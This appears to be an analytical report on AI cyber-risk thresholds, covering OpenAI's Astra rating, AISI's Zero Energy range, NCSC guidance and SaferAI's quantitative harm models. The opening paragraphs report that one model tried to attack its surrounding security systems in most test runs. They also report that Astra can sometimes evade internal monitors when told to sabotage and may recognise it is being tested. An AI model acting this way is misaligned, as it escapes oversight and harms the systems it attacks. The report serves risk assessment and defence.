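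The safeguards also have to stop the model from attacking systems on its own initiative, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI recreated some of the conditions of that incident and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but OpenAI cautions that such tests can't establish how reliably the model will behave elsewhere, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested.

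If Astra acts without permission, a monitor that reads its reasoning and actions can pause the task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI has therefore released a model that is more capable of attacks than its predecessor and behaves better in OpenAI's tests, but could hide misconduct more effectively.

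### The rating of GPT-6.2 and AISI's view

OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical when it launched the model in November. AISI had finished testing the model four days before OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Constantin reports that AISI said its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy is most relevant to the part of the definition about whole attacks. The agents had only a general goal, and their original research fits OpenAI's reference to new strategies. In these respects, the range matches the definition better than an experiment on a single piece of software does.

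The results don't fully match the definition, because the agents began inside the network and Zero Energy is only one network, while the definition refers to "targets". It is also debatable whether a network with no active defenders counts as hardened. The rating is more convincing when OpenAI's experiments and AISI's range are taken together, since the experiments show that Astra can defeat strong individual protections and the range shows that it can complete a long attack.

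AISI's support is especially useful because it comes from outside the company, but for GPT-6 Astra, AISI published it three months after the release. A check this late can show whether a developer rated its model correctly, but it can't help the public judge the release beforehand.

### The NCSC's response to Zero Energy

The NCSC responded on 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, by telling organisations to reassess their own risk. It said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the NCSC's parent agency, had warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months, according to Martin.

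The agency asked organisations to start with the systems they expose to the internet. They should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, put many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a private company network, and install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days. They should know which systems are exposed, maintain them quickly enough, and be able to spot suspicious activity on each one, isolate it and restore it.

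Next, organisations should replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they can't scan, update or monitor. Until they do, they should assume an attacker may already have got in. Across the rest of the network, the NCSC recommends stronger login methods, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Its request for updates within hours makes sense because models can now turn a published fix into a working attack, so organisations have less time than before to install the fix. Industrial operators will find this hard, since a hasty update can interrupt the process it was meant to protect.

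Zero Energy provides little evidence for prioritising internet-facing systems, because the agents began inside the network. Stronger evidence comes from real incidents in which AI models got in through exposed logins and other familiar weaknesses. The range better supports the advice on spotting and isolating intruders, because both Astra models beat a network that had good preventive controls but nobody responding to alerts.

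KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC as saying that the test does not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks. It was most concerned about those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic protection, or its own Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding guide. That is a reasonable reading of the range results, but it doesn't include how large the proportion is or how likely an attack would be.

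The NCSC also expects openly available models to reach comparable ability during 2027. OpenAI's limits on Astra apply only to its own products, so they can't prevent this, but they can give defenders time to prepare. The advice is meant to get organisations to use that time.

### Whether thresholds measure risk

Jackson and colleagues argue that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, and are weakly connected to evidence. They want thresholds to be quantitative, so that a developer can tell when a model is getting close to one. Risk also depends on factors that capability tests leave out, such as how many attackers can use the model, whom they target and how well the victims defend themselves. Jackson and colleagues propose combining evidence about capabilities and these other factors in a Bayesian network, a type of probability model.

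Events since the Berkeley paper support part of this criticism. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November involved old weaknesses and often cheap open models, so risk can evidently grow without a model crossing the Critical threshold. But the limits on access may have prevented attacks using Astra's most advanced abilities, so the lack of known attacks of this kind doesn't show that the threshold was pointless.

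OpenAI's system card for Astra partly answers the complaint that thresholds lack specific scenarios. It names three: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI says it considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort each would require. But the definition of the Critical threshold doesn't mention these scenarios, and the card doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

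The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can check them before any harm occurs, without predicting how many criminals will want to use a model or which companies they will attack. In August, OpenAI could restrict work on Astra as soon as its tests suggested a dangerous ability. If it had first needed a reliable estimate of expected harm, it would have had to wait for evidence that might appear only after the model was in use. Google's threshold refers to expected harm, which brings it closer to a measure of risk but makes it harder to check in advance.

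A threshold can be a useful trigger for precautions even if it measures risk poorly. Its usefulness depends on who interprets it. At nuclear sites, a regulator sets and enforces the standard, whereas OpenAI wrote its own threshold, judged whether Astra had met it, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Outsiders could check those judgements more easily if the threshold defined "many" and "hardened" more clearly.

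Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two levels, so the rating can't show progress beyond it. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy much faster than GPT-6 Astra did, but both are rated Critical.

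## Models that turn test results into estimates of risk

Analysts estimate how much harm to expect by combining the chance that an attack succeeds with the number of attacks and the damage each one does. Capability thresholds don't provide this estimate. Test results bear most directly on the chance of success.

### The arithmetic of layers

An attacker's chance of passing every layer of a defence is the product of the chances of passing each one, given that the attacker has already passed the ones before it:

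*P*(all) = *P*(1) × *P*(2 | 1) × *P*(3 | 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". If the attacker's chance of getting through is 50% at each of five layers, the attacker gets through all of them about 3% of the time. If it is 90%, the attacker gets through all of them about 59% of the time. An AI that raised the chance at every layer from 50% to 90% would therefore make complete success about 19 times as likely, even though the chance at each layer less than doubled.

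The AI has to help at every layer to have this effect. Suppose the attacker's chance of success stays at 10% at one layer and rises from 50% to 90% at each of the other four. Overall success then rises from 0.6% to 6.6%, and further improvement at those four layers could not take it above 10%.

The formula is easy to misuse, because testers often measure each layer separately and then multiply the results. That is correct only if the layers fail independently. In an invented example, one company in five uses a single administrator password for everything, and an attacker who tries such a company always gets through all five layers. At the other companies, the attacker passes each layer 37.5% of the time, independently. Averaged over all the companies, each layer still stops exactly half of the attackers who try it, but the layers together do much worse than separate tests would suggest:

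| Layer | Chance of passing it when tested separately | Chance of passing it after passing all earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | 50% | 89% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% |
| All five | 3% if multiplied | 21% |

Almost every attacker who reaches the fifth layer is at a company with the shared password, so that layer adds little protection. An analyst who multiplied the separate results would underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

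Multiplying the success rates from separate tests of each layer can also overstate the risk. If getting past the outer layer sets off an alarm, the inner layers will be harder to pass in a real attack than in separate tests. AISI avoids both errors by having the agent attempt the whole chain in a simulated network, though only for the networks it built.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. An attacker with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.7^10).

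This assumes that failure has no consequences for the attacker. Suppose instead that each failure has an even chance of ending the campaign, because the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. Each attempt then has a 30% chance of succeeding, a 35% chance of ending the campaign and a 35% chance of leading to another try. Success and shutdown occur in the ratio 30 to 35, so the attacker eventually succeeds 30/65 of the time, or 46%.

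The table gives the chance of success within ten attempts for a weaker and a stronger attacker:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Attacker who succeeds on 30% of attempts | Attacker who succeeds on 60% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 80% | 94% |
| 50% | 46% | 75% |
| 90% | 32% | 63% |

If defenders don't respond to failed attempts, the weaker attacker can succeed almost as often as the stronger one by persisting. Against alert defenders, persistence helps little, and the stronger attacker succeeds about twice as often as the weaker one.

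AISI's published ranges have no defenders, so they can measure how often an attempt succeeds but not how often a failed attempt ends the campaign. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its chance of eventually getting in could be anywhere from 30%, if every failure ends the campaign, to near certainty, if it can keep trying.

Attempts on the same target may not be independent. A 30% success rate could mean that each attempt has a 30% chance of success on any network, or that attempts always succeed on 30% of networks and never on the rest. In the second case, repeating an attempt on the same network wouldn't improve the attacker's chances, but trying ten different companies would. An alarm at one company wouldn't stop the attempts on the other nine unless the companies warned each other quickly.

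### How SaferAI built its models

The research organisation SaferAI made one of the first systematic attempts to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) presents nine risk models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the general six-step method.

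The first step was to choose nine scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method. They cover all five of RAND's attacker levels, from an amateur sending deceptive emails to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. Within each of two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

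The second step was to break each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the expected harm per year:

harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 "tactics", such as getting in or moving between machines. They included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack, and they treated each as either a success or a failure. They considered modelling one typical network in detail but decided against it because real networks vary too much and there is too little data about any particular design.

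Third, they estimated a baseline for each factor, assuming attackers get no useful help from AI. These figures came from incident statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, and an outside expert reviewed each model.

The fourth step was to choose indicators of AI ability. They used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ordered the tasks in each by difficulty. They ordered the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team had needed. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had an AI model rank its tasks in several ways and combined the rankings.

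Next, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They used a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Of the 43 specialists approached, nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. Every estimate had to include a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence.

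The human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, because repeating the process for all nine would have taken too much work. Murray and colleagues also simulated experts for all nine scenarios by instructing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step was Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplied the values to get a yearly total. After many thousands of repetitions, the totals formed a distribution that reflected how uncertain the experts were and how much they disagreed. Drawing all the values in a round from the same expert matters because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too.

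### One scenario in numbers

In the scenario that the human experts studied, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They steal a company's data, lock its systems and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues gave these baseline chances for the steps that could fail, each assuming the attackers have completed the step before:

| Step | Most likely value | Plausible range |
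|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Running their own code | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Locking the systems | 80% | 60% to 90% |

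Multiplying the most likely values for the nine steps gives 6.4%. The product is low because the attackers have to complete every step, even though no single step is very hard. It would be 0.1% if every step were at the bottom of its range and 43% if every step were at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show how moderate uncertainty about single steps produces much larger uncertainty about the product.

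In the baseline, ten such groups each make 200 attempts a year, and about 128 of these 2,000 attempts succeed. Each success costs the victim about $815,000 on average: $650,000 for recovery, plus the average ransom of $550,000 multiplied by the 30% chance that a victim pays. Worldwide losses total about $102 million a year. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, which they considered plausible.

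If AI raised the table's chances of getting in, running code and gaining privileges to 90% each, the attackers would succeed 22% of the time instead of 6.4%. If defenders then halved the attackers' chances at any two steps, the success rate would fall to 5.5%, below the original rate. SaferAI's models don't include such a response because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Over several years, this omission could make the estimates too high.

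The simulated experts gave these estimates for the same scenario, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets:

| Factor | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
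| Harm per year | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The baseline success rate of 6.4% came from multiplying single best guesses, while the table's figures are the peaks of lopsided distributions whose averages are much higher. The difference between 6.4% and 1.6% therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 lowered the attackers' success rate. Comparing the table's two columns is safer. The most likely yearly harm roughly doubles from one to the other, but within each column the high estimate is about 100 to 200 times the low one, so the uncertainty about how much harm these gangs do is far larger than the estimated effect of better AI.

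### What the nine models suggest

The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The relative increase was largest for amateurs sending deceptive emails, because AI could already write convincing personal messages and research the recipients. AI that solved the hardest benchmark tasks raised the estimates further.

Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so the count of seven is less surprising and doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse.

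Estimated harm fell in the two exceptions, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies, but these results are also doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average even if nobody thinks the attackers have become weaker.

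None of the four factors explained most of the increase across scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts predicted that more attacks would attract the police. The evidence that AI lets attackers shift to bigger victims was mixed. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones barely changed. For power utilities, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

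In the one scenario that both groups studied, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

If the simulated experts were equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, SaferAI's results understate how much of the added risk comes from attackers launching more attacks rather than better ones. In that case, the finding that more attacks were never the main contributor deserves little weight.

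The human estimates had problems too. One expert's estimate of a factor with AI was a third of the baseline they had been shown. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. Experts whose answers were far from the group's did not reliably report more uncertainty. The sample was also small, at nine volunteers, and their estimates can't be checked because nobody knows the right answers.

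Their discussion may be more useful than their numbers. Some argued that a lack of technical skill isn't what keeps most people out of ransomware gangs, since a newcomer also needs a reputation and one well-known gang asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work without an established gang, using old software that is already public. They also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. Someone who disagrees with the total can trace the disagreement to a question like these, which is harder with a purely verbal forecast.

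Murray and colleagues warn that their figures "should be treated with caution and not used directly for decision making" until researchers have validated them further. They think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which defences to improve first. That seems reasonable within a single scenario but harder to justify between scenarios, because the simulated experts tended to narrow ranges, which affected some scenarios more than others.

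### Bayesian networks

SaferAI stored each of its models as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain quantity. An arrow from one box to another means that the second depends on the first. Each box has a table or curve giving its probabilities for every state of the boxes that point to it. When an analyst learns something about one box, a program updates the probabilities for the others.

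A simple network can represent the invented companies with the shared password. One box represents whether a company has the shared password, and arrows lead from it to each of the five layers. With a 20% chance that a company has the shared password, the network gives the correct 21% chance of a complete break-in because it includes the common cause. Suppose auditors then find separate passwords everywhere they look, and the analyst lowers the chance of a shared password to 2%. The estimated chance of a complete break-in falls to 2.7%, although nobody has strengthened any individual layer.

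SaferAI's networks are simpler than they could be. The arrows run mainly from the benchmark scores to the factors, so the networks reflect that a better AI improves several steps at once. Beyond that, they rely on the experts to allow for earlier steps when estimating later ones. SaferAI designed them to give one overall probability, and an analyst can't use them to work out, for example, how likely it is that a gang has been inside for a week if it has already copied the data.

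Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley want to base risk thresholds on such networks, which analysts would update as new evidence arrived. They illustrate the idea with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. AI affects phishing in several ways at once. Attackers use it to improve the messages, tailor them to the recipient and automate the sending, while defenders use it to filter them out.

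The main advantage of such a network over a single test score is that it can include defenders, access to models and attackers' choices. The main difficulty is finding the probabilities. Somebody has to measure or guess them for every arrow, and the number of combinations grows quickly as more arrows point to the same box. For this reason, SaferAI linked each factor to only one benchmark. The network's structure can also be wrong. If the analyst leaves out a password shared between layers, more data about the separate layers will not reveal the mistake before an attacker gets through all of them.

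### What AI saves at each stage

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind looked instead at an attacker's costs. According to Murray and colleagues, the team drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, and divided each into the stages of the Cyber Kill Chain, an older and shorter scheme than MITRE ATT&CK. Experts then identified the bottlenecks, the stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Finally, the team measured how much AI reduces the cost of those stages.

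Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which one stage takes $40,000 and another $5,000. An AI that cuts the cost of the $40,000 stage by 90% saves the attacker $36,000, while one that eliminates the cost of the cheaper stage saves only $5,000. An AI could therefore score highly on a benchmark for the cheaper stage yet make almost no difference to which attacks people can afford. Breaking down an attack's cost by stage helps evaluators decide which skills to test.

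Identifying bottlenecks by cost can miss a stage that is cheap to attempt but usually fails, even though that stage might be the main reason attacks don't succeed. SaferAI emphasised probabilities more, partly because Murray and colleagues think likelihood is easier to compare across different kinds of risk.

Cost per success, the measure that Irregular proposed for testing, connects the two approaches. If an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 5% of the time, a successful attack costs $200,000 on average. An AI could reduce this to $100,000 by either halving the cost of an attempt or doubling its chance of success. Halving the cost still leaves defenders an average of 19 failed attempts to notice for each success, while doubling the chance of success leaves nine. Defenders who are good at catching failed attempts should therefore worry more about AI that makes attacks more reliable than about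 AI that makes them cheaper.

### Official judgements in words

Governments mostly express the risk in words, such as the "highly likely" in the NCSC's forecasts about British infrastructure. The agency's outlook to 2028 covers criminals as well as states. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency thinks China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. The agency also thinks it "almost certain" that AI will multiply what attackers can do. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%.

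NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that attackers' goals are unlikely to change fundamentally. The NCSC's earlier outlook to 2027 predicted that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 used the weaker word "likely", but for the coming months instead of years.

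The NCSC forecasts the probability that something will happen by a certain date, but not how often it will happen or how much it will cost. For example, a forecast that an AI-assisted ransomware attack on infrastructure is highly likely by 2028 would be equally correct if there were one such attack or a hundred. SaferAI instead estimates the expected cost for a given level of AI ability and doesn't predict when attackers will have it.

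A national forecast is a poor guide to the risk at one organisation. If 1,000 operators each had an independent 0.2% chance of suffering a certain kind of attack, the chance that at least one would suffer it would be about 86%. The NCSC could rightly call an attack somewhere in the country highly likely, even though the chance for any particular operator would be remote.

SaferAI's scenarios have the opposite limitation, since each covers only a small part of the problem. The ransomware scenario starts from losses of $102 million a year worldwide, while ABC News reports that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations alone almost $20 billion. Adding up the nine scenarios would not give the total risk from AI-assisted attacks, and Murray and colleagues say covering much more of that risk would take many more models.

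Murray and colleagues describe one compromise between words and precise figures, a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning whole orders of magnitude. Such bands may be about as precise as the evidence allows, since SaferAI's own range for one scenario spans two orders of magnitude. Precise models are still easier to prove wrong. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, its makers would know they had to revise it, whereas a forecast of "more efficient" attacks is compatible with almost any outcome.

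### From benchmark score to real attack

The weakest part of SaferAI's method is the step from a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success. No data links the two, so the experts had to judge what solving a particular benchmark task implies about attacking a particular kind of company.

Benchmark tasks sometimes have little to do with the part of the crime they are used to estimate. The models use Cybench results to estimate the chance that a victim pays the ransom, because some Cybench tasks involve encryption and stronger encryption might put more pressure on the victim. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this factor. They also had no benchmark for deceiving people, which phishing relies on. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large British organisations in the year to August 2026 began with phishing, flaws in public-facing applications, misuse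 of valid accounts or remote access services.

Converting a score into a level of ability also loses information. The models take as input the hardest task an AI can solve, on the assumption that it can also solve every easier one. The best agent in the BountyBench results that SaferAI used had detected five flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding the 15th would take the total past 113, so the agent was rated as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. It had actually missed 12 of those 14 and found three that were much harder.

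The benchmarks have since become too easy. SaferAI's estimate for late 2025 assumed that the best AI could solve about half of Cybench. By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could solve nearly all of it. Today's best agents would probably also score near the top of the BountyBench scale.

SaferAI's models can't be used to distinguish an AI at the top of both scales from a stronger one. They would assign roughly the same risk to Mythos Preview, which failed seven of its first ten attempts on a weakly defended range, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat a well-protected one every time. The models were meant to cover future AI, but on Cybench they had room for only about six months of progress after publication.

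Saturation at least allows the predictions to be compared with events. For small-company ransomware, the simulated experts predicted that AI at the top of the scale would cause about twice the harm of the AI available in late 2025, and the human experts predicted a much larger rise. The official figures don't yet show which prediction was closer. The NCSC's annual count of 1,831 reported attacks, 80 of them nationally significant, ends on 31 August 2026, just before the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has described since September. Even the next count will reflect changes in policing, reporting and defence as well as the effect of AI.

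The comparison also depends on which AI the attackers have. SaferAI assumed that they could use the best available model without restrictions, because safeguards in 2025 were often easy to get round. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets such access. If an unrestricted model would raise the harm an attacker does fivefold, but only one attacker in ten could get it, total harm would rise by 40% instead of 400%. This factor matters more now that OpenAI limits what most customers can do with Astra, but it will become less important when an open-weight model of similar ability appears.

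Harder tests would fix saturation, and results from simulated networks would be closer to an attacker's real chance of success than scores on puzzles. If the simulated networks included active defenders, they could also be used to estimate the chance that a failure ends the campaign. Estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they do would still depend on judgement.

Any new set of tests would require new expert estimates, and a Delphi study takes weeks or months for a single scenario. AISI estimated that hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, so human experts' answers could be out of date soon after they give them. Simulated experts can redo the estimates quickly, but researchers have compared them with people on only one of the nine scenarios.
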